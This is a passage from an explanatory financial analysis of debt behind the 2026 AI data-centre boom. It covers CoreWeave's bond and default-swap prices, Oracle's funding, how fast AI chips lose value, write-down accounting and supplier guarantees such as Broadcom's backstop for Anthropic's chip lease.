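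Two months later the mood had reversed, and on October 14 CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5 per cent. The $2.75 billion of bonds it had sold in April, which pay 9.75 per cent interest, traded at 81 cents on the dollar (MarketWatch, *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market*, 2026). A buyer at that price who held the bonds until 2031 would earn more than 15 per cent a year if CoreWeave repaid in full. Bonds sold in June at a yield of 9.675 per cent also yielded about 15 per cent by the end of that week (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*, 2026).

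The fall raised the cost of CoreWeave's next loan but not its payments on those bonds, which stay at the original rate. David Royal, chief investment officer at the financial company Thrivent, told MarketWatch that many such companies borrow for fairly short periods, "but you can't refinance it at 15%".

No large customer had defaulted, and CoreWeave's sales were growing fast. Higher interest rates in general explain only a small part of the fall. The Federal Reserve had raised its rate in September for the first time since 2023, and the yield on ten-year US government debt had reached 5.19 per cent. Junk bonds, which are rated below investment grade, paid on average just 3.16 percentage points more than government debt. The extra yield on bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the scale, had risen from 9.04 points in early May to 12.67. CoreWeave's rating was in the B range, a full category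 higher, but its bonds were trading more like CCC bonds.

Parekh reports that CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, called the price moves irrational. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also defended the company, and the shares recovered somewhat. Huang had an interest in CoreWeave's success, since Nvidia supplies its chips, owns shares in it and has promised to buy some of its unsold capacity.

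### What a CDS price says about default

The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt also roughly doubled in three and a half months. The buyer of a credit default swap (CDS) pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt for five years cost about $547,000 a year at the end of June, about $881,000 on October 12 and close to $1.1 million on October 15.

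A little algebra turns this fee into a chance of default. Let *s* be the yearly fee as a share of the debt, *h* the yearly chance of default, and *R* the share of their money that creditors recover after a default. A seller who only wants to break even charges the expected loss, so *s* = *h*(1 − *R*), which gives *h* = *s*/(1 − *R*). The chance of a default within five years is then

1 − e^(−5*s*/(1 − *R*)).

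If creditors recover 40 per cent of what they are owed, as traders often assume, a fee of 11 per cent implies an 18 per cent chance of default each year and a 60 per cent chance over five years. The New York Times similarly reported in October that bond investors were pricing in a more than 60 per cent chance that CoreWeave would miss its obligations.

| Date (2026) | CDS spread, in hundredths of a point | Five-year chance if creditors recover 40% | If they recover 20% | If they recover nothing |
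|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of June | 547 | 37% | 29% | 24% |
| October 12 | 881 | 52% | 42% | 36% |
| October 15 | about 1,100 | 60% | 50% | 42% |

The recovery assumption matters a lot, and 40 per cent may be too generous here. If CoreWeave failed, the subsidiaries' lenders would have first claim on the chips and the customers' payments, and the parent's bondholders would get whatever remained. For a given fee, a lower recovery implies a lower chance of default, because each default costs the seller more.

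The sellers also charge more than their expected losses, because CoreWeave would be most likely to default in an AI slump, when their other investments would probably be losing money too. If this extra charge made up a third of the fee in mid-October, the chance of default was 46 per cent, not 60. Some buyers may also have wanted protection against losses on AI lending in general. A bank with data-centre loans that it can't easily sell might buy CoreWeave swaps because they are available, which would push up the price even if CoreWeave were no more likely to default.

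A CDS price is a poor forecast of default. It is better evidence of a change in opinion, and CoreWeave's spread doubled in less than four months. An investor who can earn 11 per cent a year by selling insurance against a CoreWeave default has little reason to lend to the company for a smaller margin. Even an exaggerated fear of default therefore makes refinancing more expensive, which makes default somewhat more likely.

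### CoreWeave's third quarter and after

CoreWeave's results on November 10 supported both sides of the debate. Revenue was $3.66 billion, up 168 per cent from a year earlier, and contracted future revenue had risen from $104 billion to $132.5 billion in three months. But interest cost $846 million, about four times the operating income of $207 million, and debt had reached $46.9 billion, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026).

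Arun rates borrowers on a scale that the economist Hyman Minsky devised. At the safe end, a company can pay interest and principal out of its income. In the middle, it can pay the interest but must refinance the principal. At the dangerous end, which Minsky called Ponzi finance, it must borrow even to pay the interest. In the summer, Arun put CoreWeave near the border between the middle and Ponzi finance because it was borrowing to replace old debt and was close to borrowing to pay interest.

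The third-quarter figures suggest that CoreWeave was still near that border. Operating income understates CoreWeave's strength because it subtracts depreciation, which uses no cash. But customers paid $2.1 billion in advance, more than CoreWeave's whole operating cash flow (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). Without those advances, its operations would have used cash. The advances are a bit like loans that CoreWeave repays in computing. OpenAI, for example, can cancel an order and recover unused advances if events outside CoreWeave's control delay the order by 30 days.

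The principal that CoreWeave must repay in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11.0 billion during the quarter. Cape Fear Advisors estimate that, at the third quarter's pace, 43 to 62 per cent of it is outside the subsidiaries' loans, so the parent would have to find roughly $5 billion to $7 billion. If it refinanced $6 billion at 17.9 per cent, the yield on its April bonds in late November, instead of 9.75 per cent, it would add about $490 million a year to an interest bill already running at $3.4 billion, an increase it could probably survive.

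Construction is a much bigger problem. CoreWeave planned $37 billion to $39 billion of capital spending in 2026, about three times its expected revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion. A subprime household only had to replace its existing loan, but CoreWeave needs far more new money than that to build capacity it has already sold, and it earns the contracted revenue only when it delivers. The company replied in October that its contracts "more than" covered its debts, but this assumed that somebody would pay for the construction. The contracts also have to cover rent and electricity.

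CoreWeave told analysts that it did not intend to sell more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields, and Intrator added that it did not need to. That may be true, but unsecured debt had supplied more than half of its new borrowing that year, and a company unwilling to pay the 15 per cent that investors demand is in practice shut out of the market. Instead of unsecured debt, CoreWeave planned to use loans to subsidiaries, supplier financing, its own cash flow, and about $9 billion of customer advances and deposits over the next three months. Bond investors were unconvinced, and by November 25 the April bonds had fallen to about 74 cents and yielded 17.9 per cent.

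The replacement money did arrive, at a price. On December 7 CoreWeave said that it had lined up more than $9.5 billion, which Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* (2026) breaks down as follows:

- A loan of up to $4.3 billion to a subsidiary, which Meta's payments will repay. It costs 3 points above the benchmark, while a similar loan on another Meta contract in March cost 2.25.
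- About $3 billion from Jane Street, a trading firm that is also a CoreWeave customer, for new shares.
- More than $1.5 billion in advance from a new customer.
- About $650 million from selling shares on the open market.

Jane Street paid $60 for each CoreWeave share and an accompanying warrant, which is a right to buy another share at $95 until December 2031. CoreWeave advertised this as a 25 per cent premium to the last market price of $47.94. Cape Fear Advisors, using a standard options formula, value the warrant at $18 to $32, which would mean Jane Street paid $28 to $42 for the share itself. CoreWeave could still raise billions, but only by selling shares at what was probably a large discount.

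### Oracle

Oracle is much bigger and older than CoreWeave, with a large software business unrelated to data-centre loans. It has also taken on a much bigger job, a $300 billion contract with OpenAI that starts in 2027 and requires most of the construction to come first. In the quarter to August 2026, Oracle spent $28.5 billion on capital projects and had negative free cash flow of $5.4 billion, according to Ehsan (2026), in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*. Its interest costs rose 55 per cent to $1.4 billion.

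In July, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to the lowest investment grade. One more cut would make its bonds junk, which many insurers and pension funds avoid. Oracle therefore had good reason not to borrow more and to delay any payment it could.

Oracle gave a force majeure notice over Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus. Bloomberg reported that Oracle wanted to put off its lease payments if the campus was not ready in 2028. The developer is an arm of Blue Owl, the investment firm that also owns most of Hyperion.

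Holders of Oracle's own bonds might have welcomed the notice, since it showed that Oracle could avoid paying for an unfinished campus, a point that Peck takes from a portfolio manager. But the campus's banks were counting on those payments, and the Financial Times reported that their $18 billion of loans was quoted at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. At 90 cents the paper loss is $1.8 billion, or about $90 million each on average for some twenty banks, which would be unpleasant for a bank but not dangerous.

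Oracle's own debt also fell in price. The cost of insuring it against default rose, and its bonds due in 2055 traded at 77 cents on the dollar. Much of the fall in the bonds probably came from a general rise in interest rates, because very long bonds are extremely sensitive to them. Even if nobody expects the borrower to default, a bond that pays 6 per cent and has 29 years to run falls to about 88 cents when investors start to demand 7 per cent, and to about 78 cents when they demand 8.

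At its investor day on October 28, Oracle said it would raise no more than $20 billion from capital markets for its building programme up to 2030, apart from refinancing old debt. Within a week it had raised almost all of that. According to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026), Oracle sold about $9.9 billion of shares at $116 each and $10.0 billion of bonds. On November 20 it announced that it had all the funding it needed to fulfil the OpenAI contract, and that this funding did not depend on further talks with suppliers.

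The announcement was reassuring about the risk of a sudden halt, but Oracle's plan relies on credit from suppliers, and on customers providing hardware and paying in advance. The limit also excludes refinancing, so Oracle must still replace its old bonds as they mature, and it expects free cash flow to turn positive only in the second half of its 2028 fiscal year. Above all, "funded" means that Oracle can pay to build the data centres. It can recover the money only if OpenAI, which is losing billions, pays to use them.

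The new bonds were also expensive for Oracle. They pay between 7 and 8.65 per cent, close to the average junk-bond yield of 8.13 per cent in mid-October, even though Oracle has an investment-grade rating. The comparison is a little unfair to Oracle, because its longest bonds run to 2046 and most junk bonds mature much sooner.

### Whether the money stopped

Worldwide sales of AI debt fell 80 per cent, from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, Parekh reported. A single month is weak evidence, because a few enormous deals can swing the total. Meta's bond sale in October 2025 raised $30 billion, more than the whole industry sold in September 2026. CoreWeave's bonds collapsed in October 2026, but in November the larger companies were still selling plenty of debt, including $10 billion from Oracle and new notes from Meta. By late that month, hyperscalers had sold almost twice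 as many bonds in 2026 as in all of 2025.

What each borrower paid is more informative than how much they all borrowed.

| Borrower, late 2026 | Yearly rate | Who or what repays it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, five-year notes | 5.85% | Meta's whole business |
| CoreWeave subsidiary, new loan (early indication) | 7% to 7.5% | Meta's payments, with chips as collateral |
| Oracle, notes due from 2029 to 2046 | 7% to 8.65% | Oracle's whole business |
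| SpaceX, notes backed by a chip lease | 8.26% | SpaceX's rent |
| CoreWeave parent, bonds due in 2031 | 17.9% | What the subsidiaries leave over |

CoreWeave's two rates in the table differ by more than ten points. Investors would still lend against data centres and CoreWeave's chips at about 7 per cent if Meta was paying, but they had lost faith in CoreWeave's own promise to repay. Credit became more expensive for nearly everyone, and borrowers with a strong company behind them got the lowest rates.

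The financing market did close to some of the weakest companies, at least for a time. SB Energy, the developer that builds mainly for OpenAI, had planned to list its shares at a $50 billion valuation, but the listing was on hold by mid-October. Nebius, another neocloud, had raised perhaps a fifth of the roughly $250 billion its plans required, according to its chief executive. One data-centre executive told the Financial Times, "It's much harder today to finance a data centre."

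Banks have become more cautious too. On November 5 the Dutch bank ING was reportedly auctioning about $500 million of data-centre loans in one package, including a $25 million piece of the New Mexico debt. Banks usually sell such loans quietly and one at a time. Ehsan points out that nobody has said the loans are bad, and a bank may want less exposure to one industry. But if banks find existing loans hard to sell, they have less room to make new ones.

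Share buyers made similar distinctions. A few weeks after SB Energy's listing stalled, Anthropic raised more than $100 billion. So far, then, the third premise holds for particular companies but not for the industry as a whole. A developer such as SB Energy that cannot raise money will mostly build late or not at all. This is less dramatic than a wave of defaults, and it helps OpenAI in one way, because OpenAI does not have to pay for undelivered capacity.

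The autumn was also an easy test in that demand was strong. CoreWeave's revenue had more than doubled in a year and customers were waiting for capacity, yet the weakest borrowers still lost access to ordinary lenders. The replacement money came largely from companies with a stake in the same business, such as Oracle's suppliers and CoreWeave's customers. Customers pay in advance because computing capacity is scarce. If it became plentiful, they would have no reason to, and CoreWeave would need ordinary lenders again.

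## What chips and data centres are worth when a tenant leaves

The fourth premise of the subprime comparison is that in a bust the collateral and guarantees would cover less than the debt. When a lender can no longer count on a customer's payments, it has to rely on what it could sell. A subprime mortgage was backed by a house, which people would still want to live in thirty years later even if its price fell by a third. Most of the money in an AI campus buys computing hardware, and AI chips normally lose value as they age, even when business is good. How much a lender would get back depends on how fast the chips lose value, and investors and chip companies disagree sharply about that.

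### Three ways to measure a chip's life

A chip's physical life ends when it breaks. Its accounting life is the number of years over which its owner spreads the cost. Its economic life ends when it earns less than it costs to run, or when a newer chip would earn much more in the same space. These three lifespans can differ by years.

Nobody has good figures for a chip's physical life. Arun thinks it could be as short as three years, though many companies say five. Its economic life depends on how quickly better chips arrive, and Nvidia said in 2024 that it would release a new design every year. Hepp estimates that faster chips displace an existing one after two or three years, but a displaced chip can still do useful work.

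The accounting life is a company's own estimate, and it has a large effect on profit. A company that buys $60 billion of servers and expects to use them for six years subtracts $10 billion a year from its profit as depreciation. If it expected three years, it would subtract $20 billion. These are the lives that the hyperscalers had adopted by early 2025:

| Company | Assumed life of servers | Latest change |
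|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Six years | Up from four in July 2022 |
| Alphabet | Six years | Up from four in January 2023 |
| Oracle | Six years | Up from five in its 2025 fiscal year |
| Meta | Five and a half years | Up from five in January 2025 |
| Amazon | Six years, but five for some servers | Down from six for those servers in January 2025 |

Amazon was the only one of the five to shorten a useful life, citing the faster pace of AI development. In summer 2026, Arun still described the usual range as five or six years.

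Oracle's estimate that its servers last six years matters more than most because its leases are long. World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?* reports that the leases run for 15 to 19 years, while most of Oracle's customer contracts end within five, and that Oracle may need new servers partway through a lease. Even if the servers last six years, Oracle would need three sets over an 18-year lease.

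### Michael Burry's argument

Michael Burry, an investor who became famous for betting against subprime mortgages, argued on X in November 2025 that companies were stretching the accounting lives of equipment whose product cycle was only two or three years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and so overstate pre-tax profits by the same amount.

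Nvidia replied that the four- to six-year lives its customers assigned to the chips matched how long they actually used them. It pointed to its A100 chips, which first shipped in 2020 and were still busy.

Public prices for used AI chips would help to settle this, but as Hepp says, nobody yet knows what a used one is worth. Rents are the best substitute. The H100 rent in the table comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The others come from Ornn's index of actual rental deals, as reported by the Chinese news feed SpaceX资讯 in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026).

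| Nvidia chip | On sale since | Rent per chip per hour | Fall from autumn peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | $2.74 (mid-October 2026) | not reported |
| H200 | 2024 | $6.53 (late November) | 16% |
| B200 | early 2025 | $9.07 (late November) | 8.8% |
| B300 | late 2025 | $10.87 (late November) | 24% |

The H100 is the best test of Burry's argument because it is the oldest of the four chips. Rented around the clock at $2.74 an hour, an H100 brings in $24,000 a year, not far below the roughly $30,000 it cost new. Its electricity costs perhaps 10 to 15 cents an hour. Three years was clearly too short an estimate of this chip's useful life.

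The exact rent is uncertain, though. The median advertised price for an H100 in the same week was $3.53 across 36 listings. The H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100 and mainly adds memory, so a rent more than twice as high suggests the two indexes cover different kinds of deal.

A bigger problem is that chips were scarce in 2026. The rent for a B200 rose 40 per cent, from $6.38 to $8.92, in the three months to early December, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), which calculates that a cloud company could recover the cost of its chips in about nine months. Chips do not improve with age, so the rise reflects the shortage.

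Most capacity doesn't earn such rents. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that five-year contracts paid $9.7 million to $18.7 million a year per megawatt, compared with about $40 million for short ones. The cost of building the capacity, spread over five years, was $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year. A company with a five-year contract at the low end of the price range would therefore have little or nothing left over, and its profit would depend on what the chips earned in year six.

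### A tenant that left

The market began to cool in late November 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX had cut the hourly rent on small groups of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, from $15–$15.50 to $10–$12. The new price was roughly what Anthropic and Google paid in bulk, so the cut removed most of the premium that small customers had been paying because chips were scarce.

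SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its rental of about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX. SpaceX began looking for another tenant from early 2027 and asked for about $5 an hour per chip, 23 per cent below the market rent at the time. If the chips were never idle, SpaceX would earn about $2.2 billion a year from them, roughly $670 million less than at the November rent.

That is a mild loss for a landlord after losing a tenant with so many chips. But it is close to the easiest case, because Anthropic was still short of capacity and expanding elsewhere. In a slump, a landlord that loses a tenant has to compete with many other landlords for a new one.

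Elon Musk replied that SpaceX's average rent was rising. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports him as saying that groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters cost more. As a seller, he has an interest in reporting high prices, but his account is consistent with the price cuts for small groups. It may also mean that a cluster loses value if a lender has to break it up and sell it in pieces.

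Other signs of surplus appeared at about the same time. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, and brokers said in its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* that some startups were quietly trying to sublet servers. Some of the surplus may have little to do with demand for AI. Parekh points out that new American curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia could free capacity for others. By early December, 中财网 judged that rents were broadly stable and that regulation had caused a one-off dip. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows rents for three of the four chips rising again in the week to November 28.

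The falling price of the chips' output is a better reason for doubt. Phillips (2026) shows in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that chip rents rose during 2026 while token prices fell. Customers used more tokens, but their spending on AI slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the heaviest business users were slowing their spending the most.

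Rents can stay high in these conditions only if newer models get much more out of each chip or if someone else covers the difference. At OpenAI, which spends more than two dollars for every dollar it earns, investors cover much of the difference. High rents are therefore weaker evidence of the collateral's value than they seem, because they partly depend on new investment that would stop in a bust.

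### Being useful and being worth the loan

Burry's critics are mostly describing how long a chip stays in use, while a lender cares about what it would sell for. A simple formula connects the two. Let *R* be what a chip will earn next year after running costs, *d* the share by which those earnings fall each year, and *r* the return that a buyer wants. The chip is then worth

*R* / (*r* + *d*).

Suppose a chip will earn $20,000 next year and buyers want a 10 per cent return. If they expect earnings to fall by 30 per cent a year after that, the chip is worth $50,000. If they start to expect falls of 50 per cent a year, it is worth about $33,000, a third less, even if it is fully rented and next year's rent has not changed.

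Suppose a neocloud buys $100 million of chips, borrows $80 million of the price and repays $16 million a year for five years. CoreWeave's loans cover 60 to 90 per cent of equipment costs. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Years since purchase | Debt left | Value in the accounts, six-year life | Sale value, falling 30% a year | Sale value, falling 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
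| 1 | 64 | 83 | 70 | 60 |
| 2 | 48 | 67 | 49 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 50 | 34 | 22 |
| 4 | 16 | 33 | 24 | 13 |

If the chips lose 30 per cent of their value a year, selling them would just cover the debt at every date. At 40 per cent, a sale would never cover it, and after two years the lender would be $12 million short. The chips' book value stays well above the debt throughout, because the accounts spread the loss of value evenly, while resale prices fall most in the early years. So six years can be a fair estimate of how long companies will use a chip but a poor guide to what a lender would recover in year two.

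Neither rate describes 2026, when some rents rose, but declines of 30 or 40 per cent a year seem quite possible once the shortage ends. The chips that companies bought in 2026, at high prices and in record numbers, will be three or four years old around the end of the decade. They are a harder test of Burry's argument than the H100, and most of the debt financed newer chips like these.

### When a company has to write chips down

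Under American accounting rules, a company's accounts can also lag behind a fall in market value. When there are signs of trouble, such as a sharp fall in rents, the company adds up the cash it expects the assets to bring in over the rest of their lives, without discounting it for time. It has to write the assets down to fair value, roughly what they would sell for, only if that total is less than their recorded value.

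Suppose a company paid $15 billion for chips two years ago and is depreciating them evenly over six years, so they are now on its books at $10 billion. It expects the chips to bring in $10.5 billion over the next four years.

| | Before the slump | After the slump |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded value | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected cash, undiscounted | $10.5 billion | $9 billion |
| Fair value | $8 billion | $7 billion |
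| Charge | none | $3 billion |

Before the slump, the chips would sell for $2 billion less than the accounts show. They are expected to bring in $10.5 billion in equal parts over four years, and a buyer who wants a return of 12 per cent a year would pay about $8 billion for that income. The company reports no loss because the accounting rules don't require one as long as it expects to recover the chips' recorded cost.

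After the slump, fair value has fallen by only $1 billion, but the charge is $3 billion because it includes the earlier $2 billion, which had not been recorded. Write-downs therefore tend to come late and all at once. American accounting rules also forbid a company to reverse the charge if rents recover while it keeps the chips.

A large cloud company can delay the charge for longer because the test applies to groups of assets. A group is the smallest set whose cash flows are largely independent of the rest. Suppose customers buy services that use the same chips together with other equipment and buildings recorded at $40 billion and expected to bring in $60 billion. The company then compares $69 billion of expected cash with $50 billion of recorded value and takes no charge, even though the chips alone would fail the test.

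A neocloud that rents particular chips to one customer through one subsidiary may have to test those chips for impairment separately, so it could report a big loss while a hyperscaler with identical chips reported none. The earlier warning at the hyperscaler would probably be a shorter assumed life for the chips, as at Amazon. A shorter life raises the depreciation charged each quarter. Once a company decides to sell chips, it must record them at no more than their sale price, even if it previously tested them as part of a larger group.

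A lender can lose money even without a charge. If it had lent $8.5 billion against the chips in the example, the debt would have been 85 per cent of their recorded value before the slump, and selling them at the slump price would leave the lender $500 million short.

### Gartner's $3.5 trillion

The largest published estimate of possible write-downs comes from Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm. In October it warned that if AI companies kept investing at their current pace, assets that had cost them over $3.5 trillion could be at risk of a write-down by the end of 2030, rising to over $4 trillion by 2032.

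The estimate rests on a comparison of what data-centre owners need with what they will get. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, gives the main steps:

| Step | Amount, up to 2030 |
|---|---|
| Worldwide capital spending on AI from 2025 | $7.5 trillion |
| Revenue that owners need to cover spending and financing and to earn 12% a year | $8.5 trillion |
| Most AI revenue that Gartner ties to those data centres | $3.6 trillion |
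| Gap | $4.9 trillion |

Gartner expects much of what customers pay for AI to go to companies that sell software and models without owning the machines. *AI infrastructure spending* (Dina, 2026) puts the machine owners' share at less than half, and Hong puts it at no more than 30 per cent. The result depends heavily on this share. If $3.6 trillion is 30 per cent of the total, each extra ten points would add $1.2 trillion.

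The $4.9 trillion gap probably overstates the owners' losses, because the comparison stops in 2030. The $8.5 trillion appears to include nearly all spending up to that year, yet a server bought in 2030 could work until 2036. A more lenient calculation counts only the part of the equipment used up by the end of 2030. If everything wore out evenly over six years and spending from 2027 ran at $1.5 trillion a year, that part would be about $3.2 trillion. A 12 per cent return on the rest would add about $1.6 trillion. The owners would then need a little under $5 trillion, and the gap would be about $1.25 trillion, a quarter of Gartner's.

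That is still a lot of money, and including electricity and staff would widen the gap. Accounting for buildings, which last much longer than six years, would narrow it. Companies would also cut their plans long before spending $7.5 trillion on assets that were losing money. Gartner allows for this, since its warning applies only if the current pace continues.

Missing a 12 per cent return doesn't lead to a write-down either. The chips in the earlier example would return about 2 per cent a year on their recorded value and still pass the American test. Gartner does not expect owners to reach 12 per cent before the end of 2032. Its $3.5 trillion is best read as the spending that could need testing in a bad decade, and the write-downs would be smaller.

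Gartner also expects more than 80 per cent of neoclouds to lose their independence by 2030, because they face cost pressure and have little to set them apart. Lenders could fare better than this suggests, since a stronger company that buys a neocloud may take over its debts.

### Buildings and power connections

A building is better collateral for a lender than the chips inside it. The 200-megawatt campus described earlier has $5.6 billion of hardware and $2.6 billion of buildings and power supply. If the hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and the tenant leaves after four years, the hardware will then be worth about $1.3 billion. The buildings and power supply would be worth about twice that if they had kept their price.

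A data centre may lose value when its tenant leaves. Lenders often cover 70 to 80 per cent of the cost of the buildings and their power supply, so they can start to lose money once the price falls by 20 to 30 per cent. Newer chips use more power per rack and may need a different cooling system, so the next tenant might pay less for a hall built in 2026. A huge campus in a remote place also has few possible tenants. The power connection will probably hold its value best, because a new one can take years to get.

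The value of that connection depends on whether the industry is short of data centres or chips. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) count 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and forecast that more than 50 gigawatts could open in 2027, which could shift the shortage from buildings to chips. Brad Gerstner, an investor they criticise, expects about 25 gigawatts. 中财网 reports the opposite worry, that chip makers will deliver more chips than data centres can hold.

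If chips are scarce and data halls are plentiful, old chips stay rented and empty halls lose value. If there are more chips than the halls can hold, hall owners do well and remove their oldest chips first. An H100 uses about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, and earns roughly $2 per kilowatt-hour. A B300 uses about 1.8 kilowatts and earns roughly $6 per kilowatt-hour. The owner of a full hall might therefore replace an H100 with a B300 even if the H100 was still making money.

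This gives some protection to a lender with claims on both chips and buildings, because one shortage supports the chips and the other supports the buildings. It doesn't help if demand for AI falls, since chips and buildings would then both be in surplus. The assets might still be useful to society. Hepp cites the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, which became indispensable even though many of the financial structures behind their first owners collapsed.

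### When several owners sell at once

The best buyers for used AI chips are other cloud companies and labs. In an AI slump they would be short of money too, and many would be trying to get rid of capacity. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1992 that when a whole industry is in trouble, its specialised equipment is sold cheaply to outsiders who have less use for it. Hepp applies the same reasoning to chips. If several large labs stopped paying, many chips could reach the second-hand market at once, and lenders would recover less from each.

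The effect can be large even if each seller is small. Suppose 1 per cent more capacity on the market lowers chip prices by about 2 per cent, and the loan in the earlier table has $48 million of debt against chips worth $49 million after two years. If one owner fails and puts an extra 5 per cent on the market, prices fall by about 9 per cent and its lender recovers 93 per cent of the debt. If four owners like this fail together, prices fall by about 31 per cent and each lender recovers 71 per cent. Each lender may have judged its own loan correctly and still lose money because it assumed it would be selling alone.

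Instead of selling, a lender can bring in a new operator, leave the chips where they are and collect whatever rent they earn. This would often be wiser than shipping thousands of servers to a warehouse. But waiting for a better price costs much more than it did for a bank that repossessed a house in 2009, because the bank could hold the house until prices recovered. Chips that lose 30 per cent of their value every year would be worth about half as much after two years, even if the market had returned to normal.

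## Suppliers that guarantee their customers' debts

A lender unwilling to rely on the resale price of chips can ask a stronger company to cover any loss. The fourth premise of the subprime comparison is that both these guarantees and the collateral would fall short in a bust. Meta guarantees the value of Hyperion, where it is the tenant. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the guarantor is usually a supplier, such as Broadcom, Google or Nvidia, which earns money when the lab uses its chips. Critics call this circular financing because the supplier's money or credit helps pay for its sales.

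### Shares, loans and guarantees

A supplier can finance a customer by buying its shares, lending to it, or guaranteeing its debts to others. Suppose a lab buys $10 billion of chips that cost the supplier $3 billion to make, and the supplier provides or guarantees all the money. Two years later the lab fails. If it borrowed the money, it has repaid $4 billion by then, and the chips sell for another $4 billion.

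| What the supplier does | Cash it puts in at the start | What it loses when the lab fails | Its profit on the chips after that loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys $10 billion of shares | $10 billion | $10 billion | minus $3 billion |
| Lends $10 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| Guarantees $10 billion of other lenders' money | nothing | $2 billion | $5 billion |

Without a guarantee, the outside lenders would lose the $2 billion. The supplier reports the same $10 billion of sales in every case, so the sales figure doesn't show how much of the demand it paid for. Shares and loans at least appear among its assets, but a guarantee usually enters the accounts at close to zero, which makes it the easiest of the three to overlook.

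The last column shows why suppliers with high profit margins are willing to support risky customers. Even though the lab failed, the supplier comes out $5 billion ahead if it could not have sold the chips to anyone else. In a shortage like that of 2026, it probably could have sold them to another buyer, so it gains less from guaranteeing a weak customer.

The main difference for the lab is that it never has to repay money from a share sale, while a supplier's loan or guarantee usually comes with fixed payments. Amazon's stake in Anthropic therefore cannot cause a reset.

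Demand can be real even if suppliers finance it. A supplier's money may buy chips that a lab's customers will want a year later, or chips that nobody will want. PIMCO, a large bond investor, calls the demand that suppliers finance "induced" and says only ordinary customers' willingness to pay can justify the construction. It also warns that if ordinary demand takes longer to arrive than suppliers expect, returns could fall sharply while the debt payments continue.

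Broadcom, which helps Google design and make its AI chips, supports Anthropic with a loan as well as guarantees. The loan could cover about a third of a $125.2 billion, five-year lease of Google's chips, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report on Anthropic's prospectus. Broadcom could convert the debt into Anthropic shares or bring in another lender. Anthropic did not expect to use the loan before its shares were listed, which happened in November.

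Anthropic warned that certain defaults could make much of the lease due at once and also limit its use of the $42 billion loan to pay it. Anthropic could therefore lose access to credit when it most needed it. The company also disclosed "potential conflicts of interest", since Broadcom both supplies its hardware and helps to finance it.

### The $34.5 billion chip deal

The Apollo and Blackstone deal of June 2026 shows in more detail how a supplier's guarantee works. Epoch AI puts the debt at $34.5 billion, which headlines rounded to $35 billion. It pays for more than a gigawatt of tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's AI chips, and Anthropic's rent repays the lenders over five years. The special purpose vehicle that owns the racks borrows in stages as they arrive, so the lenders never have much money outstanding without equipment to back it.

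The lenders took different levels of risk. Each bought one of three tranches, which are slices of a debt with different claims on the same money. Atlas SP, an Apollo business, provided a small layer of equity below the tranches, worth $0.8 billion according to 张 in *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？*.

| Layer | Amount | What it pays | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes (senior), sold to banks | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes |
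| A2 notes (senior), sold mainly to funds and insurers | $24 billion | 5.75 per cent | Yes |
| B notes (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5 per cent | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | Whatever is left | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease, or have the racks sold and make up any shortfall on the A1 and A2 notes. Its maximum exposure is reportedly $29 billion, slightly less than the $30 billion of senior debt. This is probably because Anthropic's rent will have repaid some of the early borrowing before the vehicle has borrowed the full amount.

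Broadcom would owe $29 billion only if Anthropic defaulted when the debt was at its peak and the racks were worthless. The table shows some less extreme cases, in billions of dollars. It assumes that the racks cost $35.3 billion, that the vehicle borrowed everything on one day, and that rent repays the senior debt in equal yearly payments at 5.75 per cent.

| Anthropic stops paying after | Senior debt left | Broadcom pays if racks lose 30% of their value a year | Broadcom pays if they lose 50% a year |
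|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24.7 | almost nothing | 7.0 |
| 2 years | 19.0 | 1.7 | 10.2 |
| 3 years | 13.0 | 0.9 | 8.6 |

Even in the bad column, Broadcom would pay at most about a third of the original senior debt. The junior lenders would get almost nothing in all six cases. On these numbers, the junior notes are closer to a bet that Anthropic will keep paying for five years than to a claim on the chips, which is how Hepp, the Chicago Booth lecturer, describes them.

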